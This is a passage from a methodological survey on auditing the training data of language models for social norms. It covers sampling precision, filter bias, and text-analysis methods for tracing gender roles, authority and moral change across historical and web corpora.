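Weighting each bin's rate by its share of the corpus removes the bias: p = Σ W_b p_b, where p_b is the rate in bin b and W_b is that bin's share. The estimate becomes less precise, because a few large bins dominate the sum and the auditor has read relatively little of each. Matlin and colleagues found that, by one standard measure, the documents are about as spread out across the 576 bins as they would be across 236 equal ones. If a norm were equally common everywhere, equal sampling would therefore raise the variance of the corpus-wide estimate by a factor of at least 576/236, or 2.4. A sample of 500,000 would then give no more precision than about 205,000 documents drawn uniformly. An auditor who wants both a corpus-wide estimate and comparisons between bins may do better to draw two samples.

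### How many cases are enough

Suppose 500 of 500,000 uniformly sampled documents state a norm, a rate of 0.1%. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.001 × 0.999/500,000), or about 0.0045 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 0.09% to 0.11%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Precision falls quickly when the auditor divides the sample into groups. The table assumes that the groups are the same size and have the same rate, and it uses the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts better.

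| Group | Documents | Expected cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 500,000 | 500 | 0.091% to 0.109% |
| One of ten decades | 50,000 | 50 | 0.07% to 0.13% |
| One of 24 formats | 20,833 | 21 | 0.06% to 0.15% |
| One format in one decade | 2,083 | 2 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| One of 576 bins | 868 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.64% |

In the last two rows, the norm could become three times as common and the auditor could not tell. Estimating a rare norm's rate to within 10% of its value takes nearly 400 cases. At a rate of 0.1%, that means sampling about 384,000 documents per decade, or 3.8 million for ten decades. A keyword search would find 400 cases with less work, but it would miss other wordings and so could not give the rate. The intervals assume that every label is correct.

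### Documents, tokens and repetitions

The same corpus can yield different rates depending on whether you count documents or tokens. In Matlin and colleagues' figures, academic writing on science and technology makes up 4% of the sorted documents but 14% of the tokens, because the average document has almost 7,000 tokens. News articles on the same topic average about 930 tokens and make up 1.6% of documents but 0.8% of tokens.

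A corpus might contain one novel of 100,000 tokens, in which a grandfather says once that grown sons should obey their fathers, and 100 forum posts of 100 tokens each, all rejecting the idea. Documents opposing the idea outnumber those supporting it 100 to 1, but counting the tokens in those documents gives a ratio of 10 to 1 in favor, even though nearly all of the novel is about something else. Counting statements also gives 100 to 1 against and seems the fairest choice here, but the auditor has to find every statement within long texts.

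Developers also repeat some documents on purpose. The Dolma 3 training mix contains 3.87 billion documents, counting repeats, but only 1.26 billion distinct ones, because the developers included those they rated highly more often. Ceron and colleagues sampled from this mix, so a document that occurs three times had three chances of selection. That is appropriate for describing what the model trained on, but an auditor who wants to describe what people wrote should remove the copies first. An auditor making predictions about the model should probably keep them, though three copies of a sermon may not have three times the effect of one.

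### Dates, reprints and scanning errors

Comparing decades requires knowing when each document was written, which web corpora rarely record. Crawlers record when they downloaded a page. If a volunteer posted an 1850 marriage manual online in 2005 and a crawler downloaded it in 2024, the corpus may contain only the 2024 date. Some documents state when they were written, but these are not a random selection, since newspapers print dates far more consistently than recipe sites do. An auditor should therefore report how many documents are undated and treat any chart by decade as describing only the dated ones.

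Reprints raise a different problem, because the right date depends on the question. A study of how opinion changed should date *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 and not count later editions as evidence about later decades. Otherwise old norms will seem to persist long after writers stopped expressing them. A study of what a model learned should count every copy. Removing duplicates doesn't always help, since the usual methods look for matching text or identifiers. Matlin and colleagues matched document identifiers, which catches copies that developers made on purpose but misses the same sermon hosted on two websites.

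Scanning errors make old norms look rarer than they were. About 14% of Dolma 3 is text from PDFs, and software has to recognise the letters in any PDFs that are scans of printed pages. The sentence "A grown son should do what his father tells him" has 47 characters, including spaces. If the software misreads 1% of characters at random, it gets the whole sentence right with probability 0.99⁴⁷, or 62%. At 2%, the probability is 39%. An exact search would miss the misread copies, so the norm would appear to become more common as printing improved. Approximate search helps, and so does checking some scanned pages from each decade against the originals to estimate the error rate.

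### Whose writing survives the filters

Before training, developers remove much of what a crawler collects. They usually delete spam and duplicates, and many then use a classifier to keep the pages it rates highest in quality. How developers define quality affects whose views a norm audit will find.

In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a simple classifier trained to tell books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They applied their copy to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could link to census data. Articles from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

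They also examined 10,000 opinion pieces. Pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than pieces about food. Doubling the length of a piece raised the score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The pronoun effect is small, but it matters for norms because people often use those words when they give advice or confess to wrongdoing. The newspapers all used the same website template, so they were not a representative sample, and GPT-3's filter is now old.

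Newer filters keep different kinds of pages. Wettig and colleagues compared one that selects pages for educational value (FineWeb-Edu) with one that selects pages resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations (DCLM-fasttext). Both increased the share of politics, health, science and history, but DCLM-fasttext kept far more comment sections and creative writing. The researchers then tried to reproduce each filter's benefits by copying only its mix of topics and formats and choosing pages at random within each bin. This recovered 84% of the average improvement on benchmarks for FineWeb-Edu but only 35% for DCLM-fasttext, which suggests that DCLM-fasttext's benefits depend more on which pages it picks within a bin. An auditor can't undo this selection by reweighting bins.

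Deas and colleagues studied African American Language in twelve corpora and showed how much of it a crude filter can remove. The C4 web crawl exists in two versions, one of which leaves out any page containing a word from a block list. By their counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. Sentences that omit "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common grammatical feature before filtering and much less common afterwards. The researchers also tested sixteen filters, most of which were more likely to keep texts in the English associated with white Americans than texts in African American Language.

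Even these low counts are probably too high. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of African American Language in only 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The figure was 23% for texts above 0.9, where the classifier should have been most reliable. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

Even the genuine examples included rap lyrics, and some of the texts that resembled African American Language came from companies' social media accounts. Deas and colleagues report that over a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, although their annotators agreed little on suitability (kappa 0.19) and not at all on which texts were stereotyped. The mix of sources matters as much as the count in a norm audit. If lyrics and advertising make up much of what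 remains, an auditor could mistake the norms of a musical genre or a marketing department for those of a community.

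## Measuring gender roles

Once an auditor has a sample, it is sensible to measure gender roles first, because researchers have already built and tested methods for measuring them in novels and films. Some methods collect the words that writers attach to each character, and others score verbs for the power they imply. A third kind measures how close words lie in a word embedding, which represents each word as a vector learned from the words that appear near it. All of these methods measure associations between gender and words, not the norms themselves.

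### The words attached to characters

Underwood and colleagues based their study of gender in fiction on BookNLP, a program that processes whole books. The method has five steps:

1. Find the characters. The program picks out names and groups the variants, so that "Tom", "Tom Sawyer" and "Mr. Sawyer" count as one person.
2. Resolve the pronouns, that is, decide whom each "he" or "she" refers to. Linguists call this coreference resolution.
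3. Assign a gender from names, pronouns and titles such as "Lady".
4. Collect the words attached to each character: what she does, what others do to her, the adjectives that describe her and the things she possesses.
5. Train a classifier to guess a character's gender from those words alone, and test it on characters it has not seen.

From the invented sentence "Miss Hale sighed, for her spirits were low and the boys had teased her," the program would record a woman who sighs, has spirits and is teased. The classifier gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more typical of women, and adds up the weights for each character. It then converts the total, z, into the probability that the character is a woman, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). If the weights were 0.5 for sighing, 0.4 for spirits and 0.1 for being teased, z would be 1 and the probability 73%.

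The accuracy of these guesses measures how differently writers describe men and women. An accuracy of 50% would mean the words carried no information about gender, and 100% would mean writers never described a man as they describe a woman. Underwood and colleagues removed words that directly indicate gender, such as "girlhood" and "husband". They trained fifteen classifiers per decade, each on 800 male and 800 female characters, using the 2,200 most common words. They also kept the median amount of text per character at about 54 words in every decade, since longer descriptions are easier to classify.

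The accuracy of classifiers that predicted a character's gender from their description fell from roughly 76% for fiction from the mid-nineteenth century to 66% for fiction from the early twenty-first. Similar classifiers that predicted the author's gender from the description of one character had a median accuracy of 57.4%. Fictional men and women have become harder to tell apart, but this is still easier than telling male and female novelists apart.

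The fall doesn't seem to come from the software, because a hand check of 525 characters found no loss of accuracy in the later books. It can't come from the shrinking number of female characters either, because every classifier was given equal numbers of male and female characters. The change in authorship would have made characters easier to sort by gender. The share of fiction written by women fell from about half in 1850 to about a quarter in 1950, and characters in books by women were harder to sort, by 2.5 percentage points on average.

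The drop in women authors surprised the researchers, so they checked for it in another source by hand-labelling four years of listings in *Publishers Weekly*, an American trade magazine. Only 56% of the fiction they sampled there was in the digital library that supplied most of their books, and the decline in the listings was, if anything, steeper. An author's gender also affects how much women appear in the fiction. Over two centuries, men used between a quarter and a third of their words describing characters on women, while women divided theirs almost equally between women and men.

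The individual words associated with each gender changed even more than the overall accuracy. In early nineteenth-century novels, men had houses and women had private chambers, and "heart", "mind" and "felt" were all associated more often with women. By the mid-twentieth century, women smiled and laughed while men grinned and chuckled. In recent fiction, hair is one of the strongest signs that a character is a woman. Web corpora contain both modern text and older novels, so an auditor who lists "feminine" words from modern text would miss much of the gendering in a novel from 1850.

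Other studies have found less change. *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (Neugarten, 2025) cites a comparison of Dutch novels from the 1960s with novels from 2013, which found that descriptions of men and women stayed stereotypical.

The classifier measures an association. High accuracy shows a strong convention among writers, which is closer to a norm than a pronoun count is. But a novel that condemns confining women to private rooms also places them there, so it raises the accuracy just as a novel that approves of it does.

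### Characters on web pages

BookNLP is fairly good at identifying the gender of fictional characters. Of the characters it labelled as women, 94.7% were women, and it identified 83.1% of all the women. For men, the figures were 91.3% and 85.7%. Web text is harder, mainly because so little of it has characters.

Underwood and colleagues left out first-person narrators because the word "I" doesn't indicate gender. The same rule would exclude most people who post on Reddit, since they write in the first person. The people they complain about are often identified only by descriptions such as "my boss" or "my landlord". The 2018 study counted only named characters, so it missed those identified by a description, such as "the footman". Newer versions of BookNLP also track people described this way, but they still need a "he" or "she" somewhere in the text to determine gender. Some posters give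 their age and gender in shorthand, such as "32F", and an auditor could write a rule to read it, but those posters are unlikely to be typical.

Product pages have no plot and mention few people. A page that sells a pink toolkit "for her" clearly expresses a gender role, but it doesn't describe a woman doing anything that a program could collect.

News reports and biographies suit the method better than fiction, partly because they are shorter. Coreference resolution gets less accurate as texts get longer, so Neugarten excluded stories of more than 10,000 words. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025) lists other problems typical of fiction, including conversations among several people, many pronouns, letters and flashbacks. Most news reports have few of these. However, a short article may contain only a dozen words describing a given person. An auditor can pool the descriptive words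 for all the women, and separately for all the men, in a corpus bin, such as news articles about politics, and should hold the amount of text constant when comparing bins. BookNLP comes in two sizes, and the faster model is only slightly worse at finding people and other entities (an F1 score of 88.2 out of 100, against 90.0), so it is the obvious choice for millions of pages.

None of these methods works well for people who are neither "he" nor "she". Underwood and colleagues excluded characters of other or unknown gender from their comparisons. In *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature*, Nagaraj and Kejriwal (2022) used a much simpler method, counting names and pronouns in 2,426 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Men made up 78% of the characters on average, and male pronouns made up 74% of the gendered pronouns. They found no established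 tool that could tell whether "they" means one person or several.

That matters little for books published before 1950, but on the present-day web it removes from the data people who are the subject of many arguments about gender norms. Neugarten adds that software may lose track of a character whose pronouns change during a story. BookNLP now labels characters by the pronouns that refer to them, such as "he/him/his", which avoids guessing at identity but doesn't solve the problem of "they". An auditor should at least report how many people the tools could not classify.

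### Passages about men

*From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (Wang, July 2026) covers 150 British and American novels published between 1771 and 1930. Wang split them into passages of about 500 words, used BookNLP to count the mentions of male and female characters in each, and kept the 22,197 of 35,434 passages that mentioned male characters more often than female ones. This selection can include passages that never name masculinity outright, which a search for "manly" or "gentleman" would miss.

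Wang then fitted a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same passages and estimates how much of each passage belongs to each group. After reading each group's words and some typical passages, Wang identified six ideals of manhood. The table gives each ideal's average share of the passages in the earliest and latest periods.

| Ideal | Typical words | Georgian novels | Early modernist novels | 95% interval for the change, in points |
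|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentlemanly respectability | lordship, letter, proposal | 22.6% | 1.5% | −26.7 to −15.8 |
| Aristocratic-chivalric | knight, prince, sword | 8.4% | 1.3% | −11.1 to −3.8 |
| Country squire | squire, horse, parish | 7.1% | 2.7% | −7.1 to −1.9 |
| Christian manhood | god, sin, prayer | 8.7% | 5.7% | −6.1 to +0.5 |
| Professional-commercial | money, trade, wage | 2.2% | 11.1% | +5.1 to +13.2 |
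| Imperial/adventure | ship, sailor, wolf | 4.9% | 24.4% | +12.6 to +27.4 |

Men of rank gave way to men who earned or fought for their position, and the adventurer gained more than the breadwinner. The main trends held when Wang removed the five novels that contributed most to each ideal. They also held in British and American fiction separately, except that the commercial ideal rose mostly in American fiction.

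Without being given a list of masculine words, the model reproduced categories historians already use, which Wang counts in its favour. But Wang chose a model with twelve topics because that was the smallest number at which those categories separated, so some of the agreement results from that choice. The directions of change are more convincing, because they were the same for every number of topics from seven to twelve, except for Christian manhood, whose change was not statistically significant.

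Some of the characters counted as men may be dogs. The rise in adventure came almost entirely from a frontier topic whose words include "wolf", "dogs", "pack" and "cub", and Wang's filter for character names missed "fang" and "buck". White Fang and Buck are the canine heroes of two Jack London novels, and London calls both "he". The country squire has a similar problem, since one of Wang's example novels is *Black Beauty*, which a horse narrates.

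Selecting passages by their subject also excludes some relevant ones. Wang points out that husbands, suitors, and fathers with their children often appear in passages where women outnumber men. The selection would usually keep a scene in which a grown son defers to his father, but it would drop many scenes in which a husband gives orders to his wife and daughters.

The shares measure attention, so this method also yields an association. *Moby-Dick* adds to the share of adventurous masculinity however readers are meant to judge Captain Ahab. On the web, selecting passages by subject would still be better than searching for masculine words, at least where pages mention people by name. But an auditor should expect many football reports among the passages about men, and the resulting topics may have more to do with sport than with manhood.

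### Verbs of power and agency

Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, built a lexicon of the power and agency that verbs imply. For example, "He implored the tribunal to show mercy" and "He demanded the tribunal show mercy" describe almost the same request, but only the second implies that he has authority. For 1,700 verbs, crowd workers judged whether the verb implies that the agent (the one who acts) or the theme (the one acted on) has more power. For 2,000 verbs, they judged how much agency the agent has, meaning how decisive the person seems and how able to move their own story forward, so a princess who waits for her prince has little. The workers saw placeholders instead of names, as in "X rescued Y", so that gender would not influence them.

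*Riveter* (2023) packages this lexicon in a tool. It parses each sentence, works out which words refer to the same person, extracts every combination of agent, verb and theme, and looks up the verb in the lexicon. If the verb gives more power to the agent, the agent gets +1 and the theme gets −1. If it gives more power to the theme, the theme gets +1 and the agent gets −1. If it gives neither more power, both get 0. A person's score is the average over all the combinations they appear in.

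Take the invented sentence "Helen implored her husband to stay, but he dreaded her brother." Both "implore" and "dread" favour the theme.

| Combination | Helen | Husband | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen – implored – husband | −1 | +1 | |
| husband – dreaded – brother | | −1 | +1 |
| Average power | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If the program failed to link "he" to the husband, the husband's total score would be +1, making him appear as powerful as the brother he dreads. The separate agency lexicon scores only the agent, so "Helen waited" would give Helen −1.

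Sap and colleagues applied the lexicon to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters, 34.6% of them women. In a regression that controlled for each character's word count, the odds that a character was a woman were 0.39 times as high (e^−0.951) when the character's score for high-agency verbs was one standard deviation higher. The odds ratio for verbs that give the agent power was 0.63.

Workers agreed only weakly on the labels behind these results, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency, although most disagreements were between neutral and one of the extremes rather than between opposite labels. About 73% of the verbs in the lexicon also favour the agent, so a character can get a high power score largely by being the subject of many sentences.

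Neugarten's test of Riveter on fan fiction is useful here because the stories come from the web. She used 745 stories about Hades, the Greek god of the underworld, and Persephone, whom he abducts in the best-known versions of the myth. Hades scored as more powerful, as expected, but both characters had negative scores, and most of the same verbs contributed to each. The tool treated Persephone and her other names, Kore and Proserpina, as three different people. Some lexicon entries look odd together. "Know" raises a character's power and lowers their agency, while "ask" does the reverse. When Neugarten annotated one story by hand, she found that the tool missed many of the subtler and more figurative ways the characters negotiated power. Slang and irony, which are common in forums, are a problem for any lexicon.

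Product pages are worse for measuring gender roles because the agent can be a product rather than a person, as in "This cream protects your skin". Recipes consist largely of commands with no stated subject, so there is no person to score.

Riveter is better suited to encyclopedia articles. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) ran it on Wikipedia articles about wars, after translating those in other languages into English. The researchers also translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that every text had been machine-translated. They modified Riveter, which normally outputs only averages, to keep each combination with its original sentence.

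An auditor should copy that change, because the scores alone can't identify a norm. "A wife should obey her husband" and "No wife should obey her husband" contain the same agent, verb and theme. None of the steps Neugarten describes takes account of "should" or "no", so both sentences would probably get the same score. The method measures how gender is associated with power in the events a text mentions. An auditor who keeps the sentences can also find every one about a wife obeying a husband and use a codebook to label the writer's stance.

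### Word embeddings

The simplest way to link gender with an occupation is to count how often gendered words and the occupation appear in the same sentence. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 books from 34 countries, points out that this method counts "he went to the doctor" as evidence of a male doctor. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, and training adjusts the vectors until words that appear in similar contexts point in similar directions. Because each vector draws on all the contexts in which its word appears, a few misleading sentences matter less.

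The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the matching coordinates of u and v, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, mainly used the distance between vectors, which gives very similar results. They averaged the vectors of words such as "he" and "him" to get a vector for men, did the same for women, and measured how much further an occupation w lies from men than from women:

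bias(w) = ‖w − men‖ − ‖w − women‖

A positive score means that the word is closer to women. For a list of words, they added up the scores.

Suppose word vectors had only two coordinates, with men at (0.6, 0.8), women at (0.8, 0.6), "nurse" at (1, 0) and "carpenter" at (0, 1). The cosine similarity of "nurse" is 0.8 with women and 0.6 with men. Its distance is √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.89 from men and √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63 from women, so its bias, the first distance minus the second, is +0.26. By symmetry, "carpenter" scores −0.26. The two scores sum to zero although both words are strongly gendered, which is a good reason to publish the scores for single words along with any total.

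Garg and colleagues tested whether such scores correspond to anything outside the text by comparing them with census data on who did each job in the United States. In an embedding trained on about 100 billion words of news, the scores accounted for half of the variation between occupations in the balance of women and men (r² = 0.499), which is a correlation of about 0.71. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a later overview, reports the correlation as 0.50, which is apparently r² rather than r.

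The fit was weaker in historical text. In separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, r² was sometimes as low as 0.123, and even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the words for men. More reassuringly, the average bias towards men shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered these occupations. r² could be as low as 0.095 when the embeddings were compared with surveys from 1977 and 1990 that asked which adjectives people associated with each sex.

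The gender associations of adjectives changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top hundred by 1990. But Garg and colleagues warn against relying on single words, because the rankings are noisy. Researchers have since fine-tuned language models on books from particular decades, which lets them study more than single words.

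The embeddings also contained stereotypes that the census couldn't explain. Crowd workers' ratings of how "male" or "female" an occupation seems fitted the embedding scores better than the census data did (r² of 0.655 against 0.452). Where the embedding made a job look more female than the census would suggest, the workers usually rated it as more female too.

This is strong evidence that embeddings pick up real associations, but the score for "nurse" mixes at least three things: most nurses were women, people thought of nurses as women, and some people thought women ought to be nurses. An auditor can estimate the first from a census and the second from a survey, but the vector does not isolate the third, which is the norm.

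Embeddings don't require characters or a plot, so they are the easiest of these methods to run on web text. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* used embeddings trained on 75 languages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and on 82 from Wikipedia. It tested, among other things, whether male words lie closer to career words and female words to family words. The stereotypes were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. It seems doubtful that these countries also have the strictest rules about women's careers, so the scores may not measure norms.

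An auditor could come a little closer to measuring approval by placing "housewife" and "career woman" on a scale from "good" to "bad". The overview of cultural biases describes a study that placed social groups, such as the unemployed, on such a scale using 600 billion tokens of online text. The scores would still measure sentiment rather than rules about what people should do.

Online shops repeat menus in which "women" appears next to "shoes" and "sale", and a program will learn from these menus as readily as from an essay on marriage unless the auditor removes them. Comparing corpus bins requires a separate embedding for each, and small bins have too little text to train one. Garg and colleagues restricted their lists to men and women for technical reasons, and singular "they" would be hard to add because most uses of "they" refer to groups.

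The most serious limitation of this kind of embedding for a norm audit is that it learns a single vector for each word from all documents together, whatever the writer's stance. Finding the documents that contributed to a score requires a separate attribution method.

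## Measuring authority and moral change over time

Researchers can measure gender roles through characters, because most novels identify people as men or women. Obedience and moral disapproval have no such marker, so researchers who trace them through old texts count moral words, track how the position of a word such as "slavery" changes in an embedding, or compare whole passages with statements from psychological questionnaires.

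### Moral dictionaries

A moral dictionary is a list of words that signal moral concerns. The best known is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009. As Wheeler and colleagues describe it, six researchers listed synonyms, antonyms and associations for each of the five foundations. They dropped words that were only distantly related or had a mainly non-moral meaning, such as "just". Each foundation has virtue words and vice words. Many entries are stems, so "disobe*" matches both "disobeyed" and "disobedience", but stems can miss obvious forms, as "defy*" misses "defied".

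The simplest score for a text is the share of its words that appear on a list. The invented sentences "Clerks should show obedience and never rebel" and "Clerks should rebel and never show obedience" express opposite norms. But each has seven words, including one authority virtue word and one authority vice word, so both score 2/7, or 29%, for authority.

The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (Frederic Hopp and colleagues, 2020) replaces the all-or-nothing lists with probabilities. Crowd workers highlighted passages in news articles that they thought expressed a given foundation. A word's score for authority is the share of its appearances that fell inside authority highlights, and a text's score is the average over its words. A word can therefore count partly towards authority and partly towards loyalty, but the sentences about clerks would still get the same score because they contain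 the same words. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) notes that simple word lists often miss moral judgments that depend on context.

Wheeler and colleagues used the original dictionary. To keep common words from dominating the trends, they expressed each word's yearly frequency as a percentage of its peak, then averaged the percentages in each set. These averages can show trends but not which set writers used more often, so the similar averages for authority words (67.6) and harm words (66.3) over the period don't mean that the two sets were equally common.

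Authority words became rarer until about 1950, rose sharply until the late 1960s and then fell just as sharply. The rise and fall were most marked among the vice words, such as "disobey", "dissent" and "rebel". The peak around 1968 therefore reflects more writers discussing disobedience, and is not evidence that writers in English were calling more strongly for obedience.

Words about harm and care declined slowly until about 1960, apart from brief rises around the two world wars, then rose steeply after 1980. Wheeler and colleagues were surprised that words about authority and loyalty did not also rise during the wars, when governments were demanding both. For purity, the use of virtue and vice words rose and fell almost together (a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for authority). The long decline in purity words therefore reflects less discussion of purity overall, not a shift from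 praising purity to condemning impurity.

The words in a list can also move in different directions over time. When the researchers randomly split the fairness words into halves, the halves moved in opposite directions (correlation −0.82), so their average means very little. The authority words had a correlation of 0.93 on the same test. An auditor should run this test before charting any list.

Counting moral words only near a chosen subject gives a more specific result. Wheeler and colleagues cite work by Justin Garten and colleagues, who examined the words around "gay" in American political speeches from 1988 to 2012. Republicans used more purity words near "gay" than Democrats did, and they used more in 1996–2004 than in the previous eight years. An auditor could count authority words near "father" or "police" in the same way.

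### Following a word through aligned embeddings

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, tracked the moral associations of individual words from 1800 to 2000. They used word embeddings that William Hamilton and colleagues had trained separately on each decade's texts.

Vectors from separately trained embeddings are not directly comparable, because training fixes the distances between words but not the orientation of the whole set. Suppose "duty" is at (1, 0) and "treason" at (0, 1) in the embedding for the 1850s, and "duty" is at (0, 1) and "treason" at (−1, 0) in the one for the 1860s. The second embedding is the first rotated by a quarter turn, so both words have new coordinates even though the distance between them is still √2.

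The remedy is to find the rotation that brings one decade as close as possible to the next. Put the vectors for the same words in the rows of two matrices, A for the earlier decade and B for the later one, and choose the R that minimises

‖AR − B‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The constraint allows R to rotate and reflect the space but not stretch it. The singular value decomposition AᵀB = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, R = UVᵀ. A word that remains far from its old position after this step now appears alongside different words. However, if most of the vocabulary drifted in the same direction, the rotation could hide the drift.

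Xie and colleagues then asked three questions about each word: whether it is morally relevant, whether it leans towards virtue or vice, and which of the ten virtue and vice categories it is closest to. They used the Moral Foundations Dictionary as a set of examples ("seed words"). For morally irrelevant examples, they took words that people had rated as neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The preferred method averages the seed vectors in each class and assigns a word q to class c with a probability proportional to

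exp(−‖q − mean(S_c)‖)

where S_c is the set of seed vectors for that class. For virtue and vice, the log odds of virtue are simply the word's distance from the vice average minus its distance from the virtue average. This is the same kind of difference that Garg and colleagues used for gender. If a word is 0.8 from virtue and 1.1 from vice, the log odds are 0.3 and the probability of virtue is 57%. Such a score depends only on distances within one decade, so rotation doesn't affect it. Alignment is necessary for drawing a word's path on a single map.

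The researchers tested the method by removing one seed word at a time and having the program classify it from the others. With Google Books embeddings for the 1990s, the program was 84% accurate on moral relevance, 90% on virtue or vice, and 59% on the exact category, where guessing would give 10%. With a genre-balanced American corpus of 410 million words, about one two-thousandth the size, accuracy fell to 78%, 80% and 40%. The drop gives an idea of how much accuracy an auditor would lose by training embeddings on small corpus bins.

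"Slavery" started the nineteenth century near the border between virtue and vice and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved from vice towards virtue, and its main association became fairness. Both paths match what historians would expect, but Xie and colleagues chose these words because their history is well known. They also searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest changes, and those results are harder to interpret. "Propaganda" is among the ten nouns that moved fastest towards vice, as expected, but so are "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion". The result for "exertion" is hard to check because there is no independent record of how people felt about it in 1850.

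"Jew" is among the ten nouns that gained moral relevance fastest, and the method places it under "degradation". This association could come from antisemitic writers or from writers describing how others degraded Jews. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) addresses the next step, finding the texts behind a change.

Similar methods can track a pair of words over time. Mark Algee-Hewitt, who directs the Stanford Literary Lab, told Cousin, in *Humanities and computational analysis*, that "moral" and "inadequacy" drew together in the eighteenth century and separated again from about 1750. He interprets this as the trace of a failed idea, that people might judge an act by adding up the good it did. Once a trend is known, it is easy to find an event that seems to explain it. For example, Algee-Hewitt offers Kant's categorical imperative as one explanation,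 but Kant did not publish it until 1785, about 35 years after the words began to separate.

### Putting questionnaires to old texts

Psychologists usually measure respect for authority by asking people how far they agree with certain statements. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes one example, the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 items on six concerns, including authority. Historians can't survey people who have died, but they can look for passages in historical texts that resemble the questionnaire's statements.

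Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Dead Minds*, adapted a method for doing this to classical Chinese. It has five steps:

1. Choose a questionnaire for the attitude of interest.
2. Convert its items into classical Chinese. A program suggests real quotations from old texts with similar meanings, and the researchers discard the poor matches.
3. Turn each item into a vector with a language model that represents whole sentences.
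4. Turn each passage into a vector with the same model.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity between the passage and every item, and average the results.

A passage with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to three items about authority would score 0.5. Because the model processes the whole sentence, a passage can score highly without containing any particular word.

The language model needed further training to recognise moral themes in classical Chinese. Chen and colleagues collected 21,539 paragraphs from 667 articles and chapters with titles such as "filial piety and fraternal duty" or "utmost loyalty". They trained the model to give similar vectors to paragraphs whose titles had similar meanings. This avoided labelling paragraphs by hand, but a paragraph that strays from its title is a misleading training example.

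One test was to sort sixty questionnaire items into collectivism, individualism, strict norms and loose norms. The best sentence model got 97% right, the best method of averaging word vectors got 90%, and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 got 77%. Scoring whole paragraphs was much harder. The best correlation with the reference scores was 0.30, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4. The reference scores were rough, since they came from comparing each paragraph's title with a list of words. Current language models might well do better on both tests.

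Checking the scores against history is more informative. In the eleventh century, the minister Wang Anshi began the New Policies, reforms that divided Chinese officials. Almost every writer of the time took a position on them, according to *Stepping Into the Past With Professor Chen Yuqi* (HKU School of Computing and Data Science, 2026). Chen and colleagues scored the officials' surviving writings for authority and traditionalism, then compared the averages with a historian's record of each man's position on the reforms.

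| Officials compared | Correlation with authority score | Correlation with traditionalism score |
|---|---|---|
| 56, by degree of support for the reforms | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| 108, as opponents, neutrals or supporters | −0.31 | −0.28 |

Officials who scored higher on either scale were more likely to oppose the reforms, as the researchers had predicted. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real differences between the writers, but weaker evidence that the authority scale measures obedience. Wang had the emperor's backing, so officials who deferred to those in power should have supported the reforms. The questionnaire's definition of authority also includes defending tradition, which probably explains the result, since the two columns are almost the same. An auditor interested in obedience should use only the items that mention it.

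A larger project has since applied the approach to more than 7,000 books written between 770 BC and 1911, and to over 2,000 local gazetteers from 270 prefectures. One of the researchers summarises the project in the Sixth Tone article *How AI Allows Us to Talk With Ancient Chinese People*. Collectivism rose and fell over the centuries without a steady trend. It declined, for example, when the climate cooled between the third and sixth centuries and harvests shrank. Regions with stronger family ties scored higher on authority, collectivism and loyalty to the group, as earlier research on kinship would suggest. They also scored higher on care, which was unexpected because studies of Europe had linked strong kinship to less concern for strangers. To explain the difference, the Chinese researchers point to the Confucian teaching that people should extend the care they give their own elders and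 children to those of other families.

The researchers confirmed that their kinship findings agreed with an independent measure of how well each region had documented its family histories. But a general score for care may not distinguish kindness to relatives from kindness to strangers, so the claim about a wider circle of concern needs a separate measure.

In the method that Chen and colleagues published, a score measures how similar a passage is to a statement. Sixth Tone describes the scores as showing how strongly the writer agreed with the statement, but a passage can be similar to a statement it contradicts. "A son must obey his father" and "No son need obey his father" share a subject and most of their words, and sentence models often place such pairs close together. Averaging over everything an official wrote probably hides many of these errors, because people tend to write at length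 about principles they hold. It won't help with a web corpus full of short posts in which people argue with one another. An auditor can still use the scores to find relevant passages, and then label the stance of each.

### Words, commands and approval

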